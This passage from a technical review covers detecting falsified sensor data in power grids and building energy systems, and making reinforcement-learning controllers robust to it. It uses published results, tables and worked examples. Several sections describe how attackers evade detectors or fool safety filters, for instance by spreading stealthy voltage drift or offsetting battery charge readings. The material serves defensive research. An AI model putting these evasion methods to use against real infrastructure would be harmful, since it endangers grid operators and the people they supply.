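Here $z_t$ is the reading, $\hat z_t$ is the forecast, $\sigma$ is the typical forecast error and $k$ is an allowance for normal variation. With $k=1$ and an alarm threshold of 5, readings that are off by three typical errors add 2 at each step and trigger the alarm on the third step. Such tests suit attacks like the one in CityLearn, where the errors jumped from hour to hour. They can miss a slow drift because the forecast follows the false readings.

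*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif et al., 2026) measures this weakness with attacks that pass the residual test while gradually shifting one estimated voltage angle. It compares a CUSUM test with a pattern test based on normal estimates of the grid's state. Changes in demand tend to move the voltages in a few typical combinations, and the pattern test measures how far a new estimate lies from them. The table shows the share of attacks detected, with both tests tuned for a false alarm in 5% of normal runs.

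| Drift per step | CUSUM, 14 connection points | Pattern test, 14 connection points | CUSUM, 118 connection points | Pattern test, 118 connection points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The pattern test responds to the accumulated error, whatever the speed of the drift. It may have done worse on the larger grid partly because the runs lasted only 40 steps. A longer drift would build up a larger error, which the test might eventually catch, but after the drift had done more harm.

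An attacker can evade the pattern test by changing many voltages together in one of the normal combinations, but this is difficult if the aim is to change one particular angle. Hoque and colleagues calculated that, on the smaller grid, an average of 88% of such a change, measured by its squared size, falls outside the normal pattern.

### Learned detectors and seasonal drift

Some learned detectors train only on normal data and measure how badly a model reproduces each new set of readings, while others train on labelled attacks. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework* (Abdulin and Narimani, 2026) reports F1 scores of up to 93.91% for detecting attacks and 84.97% for locating them. The F1 score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct. Because the share of correct alarms depends on how common attacks are in the test data, a detector with a high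 score can still produce mostly false alarms in a grid where attacks are rare.

How researchers divide their data also affects the score. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of 300 decision trees that vote, to recognise five kinds of attack from half-second windows of network traffic and electrical readings. It scored 0.96 when they shuffled the windows before dividing them, which put nearly identical neighbouring windows in both the training and test sets. When they trained the forest on earlier windows and tested it on later ones, its average score fell to 0.88, and it scored 0.80 on the final quarter of the data.

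The recordings lasted only minutes, so changes between seasons could reduce accuracy far more. A detector trained on summer data may treat the first cold week, when heat pumps run all night, as an attack. Regular retraining helps, but it can also lead the detector to accept an attack that grows slowly. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that ordinary changes in load often triggered false alarms in learned detectors. A check based on the network's structure consistently identified the attack period on all four test grids.

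A detector's inputs matter more than computing power, which is rarely the obstacle. The random forest trained in 0.8 seconds and took 0.3 milliseconds per window. Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on recorded grid-control traffic using only message headers, which contain information such as the sender and message type. It flagged 98% of the windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those with replayed messages, but only 11% of those with changed values. A better model would not solve this, because the headers do not contain the values.

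Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that detectors tested only in idealised simulations often fail when exposed to real measurement noise, communication delays and protection equipment. They expect results from hardware-in-the-loop tests to transfer much better.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

An attacker who knows a detector's normal range can search that range for the most harmful false data. Haque and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a simulated home heating and ventilation system, using activity records from two real homes. The controller adjusts the air supply to each room based on who is there and what they are doing. The detector learned which combinations of arrival time and length of stay are normal for each person and room. For example, someone who enters the bathroom at 2 p.m. might normally stay for 20 to 30 minutes or 40 to 50 minutes, so a reported stay of 35 minutes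 would raise an alarm.

The system also applied fixed rules. The number of people reported in the rooms had to match the count from a protected counter at the entrance, and the air-quality readings had to be consistent with that number.

The simulated attacker used reinforcement learning to find the sequence of false locations that wasted the most energy without breaking these rules. It also switched on appliances when the occupants were unlikely to notice. In the first home, energy normally cost $173 over the month. The attack raised this to $810 when the attacker had all the detector's training data, and to $656 with about half of it. In the second home, the corresponding costs under attack were $419 and $320.

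Every attack schedule passed the detector because the search had already excluded any stay the detector would reject. The results are useful for showing how much waste is possible within behaviour the detector accepts. The cost also includes the appliances, so false data did not cause all of it. The attacker knew the control method and had access to every sensor. When access was limited to afternoons and the two most costly rooms, the kitchen and bathroom, the attack on the first home cost $511. Adding two more rooms raised the cost by just over a dollar, which suggests protecting the kitchen and bathroom sensors first.

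Hoque and colleagues found a similar weakness in a learned grid detector. When an attacker searched for false data consistent with the grid's physics, the share of attacks caught fell to 26%. Training the detector on such attacks raised this to 53%, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary data. Another defence classified several randomly disturbed copies of each input and took a vote. It made a different detector more robust but produced false alarms in 9.1% of normal windows.

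### Active tests

Attackers can study a fixed detector in advance, but they cannot prepare for a random signal the operator has not yet chosen. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, developed a general theory of this defence. In a simple system, the controller adds a small secret signal $e_t$ to its normal command $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,(u_t+e_t)+w_t$$

Here $x$ is the quantity being controlled, $a$ and $b$ describe the system's behaviour, and $w_t$ is random disturbance. Genuine readings must contain the effect of the secret signal $e_t$. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor data to hide the attack. A recording like that would not contain the effect of a new secret signal.

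Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that, under certain conditions, malicious sensors can avoid detection only if the average power of the distortion they add is zero. The proof assumes a linear system with known equations and a secure communication network. The secret signal also disturbs the equipment, so designers have to balance better detection against worse control, as *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) explains.

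A transmission operator can instead vary the properties of its power lines unpredictably, an approach called moving target defence. An attacker who needs the matrix $H$ to construct consistent false readings then has an outdated version. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, this is most useful against slow, stealthy attacks, but it adds operating costs.

### Active testing in a virtual power plant

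*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, published in October 2026, applies active testing in a virtual power plant, whose operator controls many small devices but has no map of the network. A utility with a map could plan the test in advance, as in *Sequential Perturbation-based FDIA Detection using DERs for Unbalanced Distribution System*, which selects the cheapest set of devices that can produce a strong enough signal at every sensor. The virtual power plant has to learn the network's response from measurements instead.

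Some of its devices change their active and reactive power by small secret amounts, while others measure the voltage. The detector uses data from normal operation to estimate the coefficients $x_p$ and $x_q$, then compares the expected voltage changes with the measured ones:

$$\Delta\hat V(t)=x_p\,\Delta P(t)+x_q\,\Delta Q(t),\qquad T=\sum_t \Delta V(t)\,\Delta\hat V(t)$$

$T$ should be close to $\sum_t\Delta\hat V(t)^2$ if the response is present and close to zero if it is missing. A value below a threshold between the two raises an alarm.

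Let $r$ be the square root of that sum, divided by the typical voltage noise. With the threshold halfway, the false alarm and missed attack rates are each about 16% when $r=2$ and 2.3% when $r=4$. The operator can double $r$ by doubling the power changes or by making the test four times as long. The paper treats an attack as the default assumption, so its "probability of false alarm" is the probability of finding the response during an attack, which most operators would call a missed attack.

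The paper uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds, to choose the power changes. The operator first chooses the size and length of the secret changes. The attacker can then falsify voltage readings, alter power commands or block measurements, and chooses the attack that offers the most disruption after accounting for effort and the risk of detection.

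The operator does not know the attacker's type, aggressiveness, stealth or timing. It assigns a probability to each possibility, updates these probabilities after each round and calculates which changes would work best on average. A reinforcement-learning policy then adjusts these changes to the latest voltages, with penalties for large changes and for moving far from the game's solution. The defence therefore contains a learned controller that could itself receive false readings.

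The main simulation used 62 devices on a network with 123 connection points. The next table gives the F1 score (1 is perfect) for identifying the attack type, averaged over the three types and ten runs, with the standard deviation. TD3, like PPO, is a standard training algorithm.

| Method | Attacker's behaviour changes | Network changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the game | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.72 ± 0.10 | 0.72 ± 0.10 |
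| TD3 alone | 0.51 ± 0.18 | 0.52 ± 0.17 | 0.52 ± 0.17 |
| PPO with the game | 0.65 ± 0.24 | 0.59 ± 0.18 | 0.59 ± 0.19 |
| PPO alone | 0.66 ± 0.23 | 0.63 ± 0.24 | 0.63 ± 0.26 |
| Random secret changes | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.50 ± 0.23 | 0.52 ± 0.20 |
| CUSUM | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.20 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |

The game helped TD3 but not PPO, and the best method's lead over PPO alone is small given the variation between runs. Adding the game to TD3 raised the signal-to-noise ratio by only 0.14 decibels, or about 3%, which seems too small to explain such a large improvement in the score. The low CUSUM scores are less surprising, since the test is designed to detect a change, not to identify its cause. None of these scores measures how often the methods would raise an alarm in normal operation.

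To test a network change, the researchers opened one switch and closed another to connect two different points. They kept the policy and coefficients from the original layout, and the best method's score did not fall. The method needs no map of the network, but the voltage response still depends on the layout. The paper warns that a larger reconfiguration could make the coefficients wrong, and the operator would then have to re-estimate them from new data. That data would have to be free of attacks, or the detector could learn a false response as normal.

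The changing attacker in these tests varied the strength and timing of its attacks but did not try to cancel the secret signal, replay old data or coordinate attacks on several devices. The paper's equations model false readings and altered commands as errors added to the genuine values. A constant added error would leave the expected response intact, so a test that checks only for that response could miss it.

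During operation, each round requires one calculation by the policy, the detector's sum and an update of the probabilities. The paper describes this as fast enough for dispatch every five minutes and suggests solving the game less often, but it gives no measured times.

### Why most alarms may be false

With a check every five minutes, a detector runs 288 times a day. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore produces about three alarms a day, or 1,051 a year, without any attack. Suppose one two-hour attack occurs each year, covering 24 checks, and the detector flags 90% of them. The probability that a given alarm is genuine is

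$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}\approx 2\%$$

where $p=24/105{,}120$ is the share of checks made during an attack, $d=0.9$ is the detection rate and $f=0.01$ is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be genuine, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one false alarm every 17 days. A vendor monitoring 5,000 batteries at the original 1% rate would receive 14,400 false alarms a day.

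Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the 2%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson likewise concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness in computer networks.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 35 days if errors were independent, but they often aren't, because a heatwave or a faulty meter can distort many consecutive checks. Waiting also gives the attacker another five minutes.

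Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time. Hoque and colleagues' traffic detector had a rate of 2.4% per two-minute window, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. The 5% target for their drift tests applied to whole runs. With 40 five-minute steps per run, that would be about one false alarm every three days.

### What the controller should do after an alarm

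Because most alarms may be false, the first automatic response must cause little disruption. A battery that stopped for an hour after each of three daily alarms would be idle for an eighth of the day, and an attacker could stop it by triggering alarms.

The controller can instead stop using the suspect reading and estimate the value from other data. Rafy and colleagues' inverters start from the last trusted voltage and update it using reported power changes, giving less weight to neighbours they distrust. They then combine the normal command with one based on this estimate:

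$$q=(1-g)\,q_{\text{normal}}+g\,q_{\text{safe}}$$

The value of $g$ rises from 0 to 1 as evidence of an attack grows. When one inverter was attacked, the defence reduced the deviation from normal operation by 26% compared with no defence. When three were attacked, it reduced the deviation by only 3%, although the alarm came just as quickly. When the attacker replayed old readings, the deviation was 24% larger than with no defence, so a poorly supported response can do more harm than the false data.

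A battery controller could switch to estimating the battery's charge from recent charging and discharging, but errors build up. If the power meter is off by 2%, the estimate will be wrong by 4 kWh after 200 kWh have passed through the battery, which is two percentage points for a 200 kWh battery. The estimate is therefore acceptable for a few hours but not for weeks. If no trustworthy reading is available before the error grows too large, a simpler fallback controller should take over.

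The controller also needs a rule for when to start using a flagged sensor again. In Rafy and colleagues' design, the flag expires after at most 45 minutes, but the simulated attacks lasted four hours, so an attacker could wait for the timer to run out. Requiring an independent measurement to confirm the sensor's reading first would prevent this, but it would keep a healthy sensor out of use for longer after a false alarm.

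## Training policies to withstand falsified inputs

No detector catches every false reading, so some will reach the policy. Adversarial training falsifies the policy's inputs while it learns, in the hope that it will choose actions that still work when its readings are somewhat wrong.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training maximises the expected reward with true readings. Robust training maximises the reward that remains after an attacker has done as much damage as a budget allows:

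$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t=\pi(\nu(s_t)),\quad \|\nu(s_t)-s_t\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here ν is the attacker's rule for replacing the true state $s_t$ with a false one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that this problem may have no optimal policy, meaning one that does at least as well as every other policy in every state.

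A simplified battery example shows why. Suppose the battery should discharge when full and charge when empty, and an attacker can make either condition look like the other. A policy that trusts the reading is then wrong every time. Choosing by coin toss is right half the time in both conditions. Always charging does better than the coin toss when the battery is empty and worse when it is full.

The proof covers policies that use only the latest observation. A policy with memory can also use earlier observations. For example, a reading of "empty" is suspicious after five hours of charging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) that policies with memory could be more robust in simulated robot tasks.

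### Approximating the worst attack

Finding the exact worst attack is impractical for a large neural network, so training relies on an approximation. The simplest is to run a gradient attack on some of the observations the policy learns from. This can fail badly, as Zhang and colleagues found in a 2020 paper with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table gives Hopper's average reward.

| Training | No attack | Strongest of five attacks |
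|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,168 | 734 |
| Gradient attacks on half the steps | 174 | 42 |
| Penalty on changes in action | 3,704 | 1,224 |

Training under gradient attacks left the robot barely able to move, even with true readings. This may be partly because the attack searched for readings that made the robot's situation seem bad, which are not necessarily the readings that lead to the worst action.

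The penalty works differently. It adds a term to the training loss that grows when a permitted error can change the action:

$$\kappa\sum_{s}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\big\|^{2}$$

The number κ sets the strength of the penalty. The justification is a limit on adversarial regret. Let $D$ be the largest difference that a permitted error can make to the policy's action probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions), and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward or loss in one step. The worst attack then costs at most

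$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}D$. But no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, the gap between the best and worst possible totals. The bound is therefore tighter than this limit only if $D$ is below about 1%. It is a good reason to keep $D$ small, but a weak guarantee in practice.

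The attacker can also be a second learned agent. When the policy is fixed, finding the worst false readings is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the two agents in alternation. The attacker must be able to run the policy repeatedly but does not need its parameters, and it can plan over many steps. In tests on two simulated robots, an earlier gradient attack mostly brought them to a halt, while the learned attacker made them move backwards.

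Energy researchers have tried each of these approaches. The wind-farm study described earlier used learned attackers. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, by Sungjoo Chung and Ying Zhang, cites two other studies, one that trained a solar-inverter controller with a penalty on changes in action and one in which a microgrid attacker and defender learn against each other. Chung and Zhang train their own controller on gradient attacks.

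### A voltage controller trained on attacked readings

Chung and Zhang added 20 solar installations to PowerGym's network of 123 connection points. The policy controls the solar inverters along with PowerGym's usual devices. It is a double deep Q-network, which estimates the long-term value of each available action and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

The attacker knows the policy's parameters and can change only the voltage readings, each by up to 0.1. One version of the attack takes a single large gradient step, and the other takes 20 smaller ones. Training lasted 9,000 simulated days. The first 1,000 had no attacks, so that the policy could learn the basic task. After that, attacks occurred about half the time.

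Each test covered 50 days, or 1,200 hourly decisions. A violation is one connection point more than 5% from nominal voltage in one hour.

| Training | Attack in the test | Average reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Ordinary | One step | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | 20 steps | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| One-step attacks | None | −6.88 | Not reported |
| One-step attacks | One step | −9.43 | 0 |
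| One-step attacks | 20 steps | −10.35 | 257 |
| 20-step attacks | None | −6.73 | Not reported |
| 20-step attacks | One step | −9.16 | 0 |
| 20-step attacks | 20 steps | −8.49 | 0 |

For the ordinary policy, the 20-step attack raised the average from 0.5 violations an hour to 4.5. The one-step attack caused fewer violations but reduced the reward more, probably because the reward depends on the size of each violation, as well as on device wear and energy losses.

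Training on the 20-step attack removed all violations under both attacks, whereas training on the one-step attack left 257 violations under the 20-step attack. The best policy sometimes switched equipment more often, with 8.7 switching operations an hour under one-step attacks and 6.2 under 20-step attacks.

These improvements are striking, but the ordinary policy was a weak baseline. It broke the voltage limits 650 times with no attacker present and learned more slowly than the other two. Some of the gain may come from training on more varied inputs. A fourth policy trained with random errors of the same size would have shown how much, but the study did not include one. The study also does not report how much the results varied across repeated training runs.

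The test attacks also have a weakness, because they use the policy's own value estimates to decide which readings to falsify. Zhang and colleagues (2020) warn that such attacks fail when those estimates give a poor direction. On Hopper, an attack of this kind reduced the reward only to 1,799, while the strongest attack reduced it to 734. Zero violations could therefore mean either that the policy became robust or that its value estimates became less useful to the attacker. An attacker trained against the finished policy would be a better test.

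### What an error of 0.1 means

Chung and Zhang give the budget of 0.1 without a unit. PowerGym, by Fan and colleagues, expresses each voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, usually between 0.8 and 1.2. Chung and Zhang do not mention rescaling these values, so 0.1 most likely means 10% of nominal voltage, or 12 volts on a 120-volt supply. *PowerZooJax* (2026), another grid simulator, divides the deviation from nominal by 0.1, so the same budget there would mean an error of only 1% of nominal voltage.

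The permitted voltage band runs from 0.95 to 1.05, so an attacker who can introduce an error of 10% can make any acceptable voltage look like any other. Each regulator can raise the voltage by at most 10%, in 16 steps of 0.625%. A controller that acted on a reading 10% too low could move a regulator from its middle setting to its highest to correct a fault that did not exist.

This makes the zero violations harder to interpret. With a budget this large, the voltage readings may contain almost no information about where in the band the true voltage lies. The trained policy may have learned to rely on inputs the attacker did not alter, such as the previous device settings. The test days came from three recorded demand profiles, scaled up or down by at most 20%, so a nearly fixed set of settings might have been enough. Running the policy without voltage readings would show whether it needs them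 to avoid violations.

Errors of this size would also be easy to notice. The one-step attack changed 92% of the altered readings by the full 10%, and the 20-step attack did so for 44%. A true voltage of 1.00 would then appear as 0.90 or 1.10, which should set off an ordinary voltage alarm. The experiment is a severe stress test, but it provides little evidence about stealthy attacks, which might be limited to errors of 1% or 2%.

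### Topology controllers and line outages

Adversarial training of grid controllers goes back to at least 2021. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to disconnect power lines while the controller still received true readings. On a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, the attacker could attack once every 50 five-minute steps and target about a sixth of the lines. A full test lasted 864 steps, or three days.

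The attackers worked against controllers they had not been trained against. An attacker trained against the winner of a 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network contest cut the third-placed controller's survival from 451 steps to 98. An attacker trained against a much weaker controller did less damage to the winner, cutting its survival from 790 steps to 444. Pan and colleagues conclude that hiding a controller's code is not a sufficient defence. Their attackers seem to have learned which lines are critical, and that depends more on the grid than on the controller.

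They then retrained the winning controller with a fixed attacker. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout.

| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random outages | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker extended the controller's survival under that kind of attack from under four hours to nearly 28 hours (333 steps). Training on random outages helped against random outages but not against the learned attacker. The longer survival time is probably optimistic because the attacker did not adapt to the retrained controller. Pan and colleagues left the full min-max problem, in which both sides keep learning, for later work.

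Many of the successors still use random disturbances. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) trained policies on several rewards at once and disconnected lines at random. The policies completed 94.8% of the possible steps when there were no outages, 97.7% with up to two outages a day and 90.3% with up to four. Outages should not improve performance, so the higher figure with up to two a day suggests that differences of a few points are noise. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a controller on a 14-point grid lasted about 95% as long under disturbance as without it. *Fuz-RL* (2026) tested frequency control on a 39-point grid with random measurement errors of typically 0.1 Hz, and reports 11.6% more reward and 17.6% less risk than the method it builds on. The wind-farm study showed that results with random errors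 can be a poor guide to how a policy handles errors chosen by an attacker.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents a newer controller for the same kind of task that does not use adversarial training. The controller combines optimisation with short simulations of what would happen next, and it completed 189 of 208 test scenarios in a 2026 challenge. Part of its protection comes from a benchmark rule that cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines open to attack there is already disconnected, so the controller can prevent attacks by keeping a line out of service. The paper warns that a real attacker could choose another line and exploit the lost spare capacity.

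### Guarantees for every error within a budget

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee for every error within the budget, including errors that no attacker has yet found.

One way to obtain such a bound is to design the network with a limit on its sensitivity. If the output can change by at most $L$ times the largest input error, then

$$|\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)|\le L\,\varepsilon$$

The earlier linear battery policy, with 31 inputs, has an $L$ of 15.5, so errors of 0.03 could move its action by 0.465. With an $L$ of 2, they could move it by at most 0.06, or 6 kW for a 100 kW inverter. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build networks with such limits, which give a certificate from a single run. However, a lower $L$ also slows the response to real changes. With an $L$ of 2, at least one input would have to cross its whole range before the battery could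 swing from full charging to full discharging.

Small errors in the action can add up over a day, so a bound on the action does not by itself bound the harm. Other methods therefore certify the total reward. *CROP* (2021) adds random noise to the policy's inputs to smooth its responses, then calculates a minimum reward for the smoothed policy.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends this approach to goals that penalise bad outcomes more heavily. Some risk aversion during training raised the guaranteed minimum, but too much made the policies overly cautious and lowered it. The tests covered standard control problems and a machine-replacement task, but no energy systems.

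The budget in these certificates can allow much smaller changes to each reading than its value suggests. Li and colleagues limit the combined size of all errors over the whole test. A day of hourly readings from 123 points contains 2,952 voltages. If the combined budget is a Euclidean distance of 0.1 and the attacker spreads it evenly, each reading can change by only 0.0018. Chung and Zhang's attacker could change each reading by 0.1, which is a combined budget of 5.4 by the same measure.

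In energy, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks that, like those in the poisoning experiments, imitate a dispatch solver. The networks do not use reinforcement learning, but the paper shows what certification involves on grids of up to 793 connection points. The method replaces each demand figure with its whole range, from 60% to 100% of nominal, and calculates how far the outputs could vary. A fast version of this calculation runs during training and penalises the worst case, and a slower, more precise version checks the finished network.

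On the largest grid, an ordinary neural network's worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests was 1% of nominal. The certified limit was 5,300%, a physically absurd figure that mainly reflects how loose the calculation was. Training with the worst-case penalty lowered the limit to 35%, while the worst violation in the tests was 5%. The true worst case lies between 5% and 35%, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that 35% is far too much for a real grid. Results for the smallest grid were better, with line overloads ruled out entirely. The penalty increased training time on the largest grid from about 20 hours to 28.

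The guarantee covers every demand figure in the range, but it assumes that the reported figure is true. If an attacker reports 60% of nominal demand when the real figure is 100%, the network can produce a plan that respects every limit at the reported demand but may violate some at the real demand.

### What robustness costs in normal operation

The evidence is mixed on whether preparing a policy for attacks makes it perform worse without them. The robust battery policy in CityLearn used more electricity when it wasn't attacked, whereas Chung and Zhang's voltage controller and the 2021 topology controller both performed better without attacks. In the latter two studies, the ordinary policy had clear room for improvement, and the attacks may have worked as extra practice. Giraud and colleagues' penalty reduced cost performance from 97.8% to 95.8% of the optimum on one grid and raised it from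 97.4% to 98.8% on another.

Making a near-optimal policy robust to falsified inputs unavoidably sacrifices some performance. Suppose a 200 kWh battery must always keep 40 kWh for power cuts, and its charge reading may be wrong by five percentage points, or 10 kWh. A robust controller has to stop discharging when the reading shows 50 kWh. If the reading is correct, 10 kWh goes unused, which costs about €0.95 a day at the Portuguese tariff. This cost is modest for dependable backup, but it rises in proportion to the error the controller has to allow for.

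### Choosing the training attacker

Robust training tends to protect against the attacks it included. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compared robot policies trained against two different learned attackers. Each policy did better against its own attacker, though the one trained against the stronger attacker lost less performance when the attackers were swapped. Schott and colleagues found the same pattern with error size. Simulated running robots trained with errors of one fixed size coped well with that size, but much less well with considerably larger or smaller errors. Varying the size at random during training gave broader protection.

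Training against the strongest possible attacker can also fail, because if every action leads to failure, the policy receives no signal about which actions are better. Chung and Zhang avoided this by delaying the attacks. Pan and colleagues found training from scratch difficult, so they started from a trained controller.

Schott and colleagues instead adjust the attack at each step. The attack must leave a well-adapted policy able to earn the worst-case return plus a chosen share α of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. If the normal return is 100, the worst case is 20 and α is 0.6, the policy must still be able to earn 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The attack is therefore weaker at critical moments and stronger when mistakes are easy to repair. An α of 0.6 gave the best results, ahead of both fixed and random error sizes, and preserved more of the normal performance. The experiments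 used one robot task and three training runs per setting, so the best value for a battery or a grid could be quite different.

The site's checks are a more practical starting point for the budget. If software rejects any voltage reading more than 2% from its expected value, training the policy to withstand sudden errors of 10% sacrifices performance for no benefit. But if the expected value is based on earlier readings, a slow drift can exceed 2% in total without being rejected. The budget then has to cover the largest total error that can build up before something independent, such as a second meter, reveals it.

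## Limits, fallback controllers and testing before deployment

A second meter may reveal a false reading only after the policy has acted on it. Until then, other controls have to keep the equipment safe. Most of them check or replace the policy's commands, so they are only as reliable as the information they use.

### Limits and safety filters

The most dependable safeguard is a fixed limit in the equipment. An inverter with a 100 kW rating delivers no more than 100 kW, whatever the policy outputs. But a fixed limit has to allow any power level that is ever useful. For the site battery in the threat-modelling example, charging at 100 kW is useful at night but would overload the 150 kW grid connection in the evening, when the building already draws 90 kW.

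A safety filter is software that recalculates the limits at every step. If the policy requests an unsafe action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'\in A(s')}\;\|a'-\pi(s')\|$$

Here $s'$ is the reported state, and $A(s')$ is the set of actions that are safe in that state. When the building draws 90 kW, the battery may charge at up to 60 kW, so the filter reduces a request for 100 kW to 60 kW. The policy and the filter both use $s'$. If an attacker falsifies $s'$, the filter still guarantees that the action is safe in the reported state, but the action may be harmful in the real one.

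### How a filter can approve a harmful discharge

Suppose the site battery must keep 40 of its 200 kWh for power cuts, enough to run 20 kW of essential equipment for just under two hours. One evening it holds 50 kWh, and the policy asks to discharge it at 80 kW. The filter checks whether a quarter-hour at that power would use up part of the reserve. With a 5% loss, the largest permitted power in kilowatts is

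$$P_{\max}=\frac{0.95\,(E-40)}{0.25}$$

where $E$ is the reported charge in kWh. With the true value of 50, the filter cuts the discharge to 38 kW, and the battery ends the quarter-hour with 40 kWh.

Now suppose an attacker adds 90 kWh to every charge reading. The filter receives 140 kWh, calculates a limit of 380 kW and approves the full 80 kW. The readings fall at the normal rate as the battery discharges, so they look plausible. After 36 minutes the battery is empty, and a power cut would shut down the essential equipment immediately.

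| Set-up | Charge the filter uses | Approved discharge | True charge after 15 minutes | True charge after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reading | 50 kWh | 38 kW | 40 kWh | 40 kWh |
| False reading | 140 kWh | 80 kW | 29 kWh | 0 kWh |
| False reading, filter with an independent sensor | 46 kWh | 23 kW | 44 kWh | 44 kWh |
| False reading, limit in the inverter | 140 kWh | 80 kW, but the inverter stops after four minutes | 44 kWh | 44 kWh |

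In the third row, the filter also receives an estimate from a separately wired sensor that is accurate to within 4 kWh. Before a discharge, the filter takes the lower of the two values and subtracts 4 kWh. Before charging, it would take the higher value and add 4 kWh. An attacker who controls only the network reading can then make the filter stricter but never more permissive. The site gives up the use of 4 kWh, and the attacker can still stop the battery from discharging by reporting that it is empty.

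In the last row, the inverter reads the separate sensor and enforces the reserve itself. It stops at 44 kWh even though the policy and the filter both send commands to continue. This protection fails if an attacker can change the reserve setting remotely.

Both repairs assume that the attacker cannot reach the second sensor. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) tested the same idea on a drone, and the filter kept the drone out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

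### What filters achieved in energy simulations

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) simulated the heating of one bedroom in a Swiss research apartment. A grid operator can ask the building to use, for example, 30% less energy than usual for several hours. The learned policy failed to meet some of these requests, even though its reward penalised failure.

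The filter divides the energy that the building may still use by the time left, which gives an average valve opening $u_1$. It then caps the policy's choice at

$$u_{\max}=\min\big(u_1(1+\tau),\,1\big)$$

The tolerance τ is larger when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and it shrinks towards the end of the period. The next table shows the results for one simulated month. One degree-hour of comfort violation is one hour spent one degree outside the comfort range.

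| Controller | Cost (Swiss francs) | Energy (kWh) | Comfort violations (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 40.75 | 134.62 | 97.12 |
| Policy without requests | 21.41 | 67.95 | 75.62 |
| Policy with requests | 18.07 | 63.68 | 100.56 |
| Policy with requests and filter | 19.42 | 69.02 | 103.56 |

With the filter, the building met every request. Cost rose by 7%, energy use by 8% and comfort violations by 3% compared with the same policy without the filter. According to the paper's abstract, the filter leads to lower energy use than a standalone policy, but the monthly figures do not show this in either comparison.

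Jüni and colleagues did not simulate an attacker. The filter relies on a meter reading of the energy the heating has already used. If an attacker made the meter show half the true amount, the filter could let the building use up to twice the agreed energy while reporting full compliance. A false temperature reading would do less harm, because the filter recalculates the remaining energy at each step and allows less later if the building uses more early on.

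Filters for power grids have to consider many lines at once. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, software simulates each proposed switching action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. The table shows averages from 20 tests on a grid with 14 substations. Each test began with a line outage and lasted at most 200 steps.

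| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter tripled the survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits. After an outage, a line may already be overloaded, and blocking a bad action does not relieve it. On a larger grid, the policy lasted all 200 steps without the filter, with a peak loading of 88%, so the filter had little to prevent.

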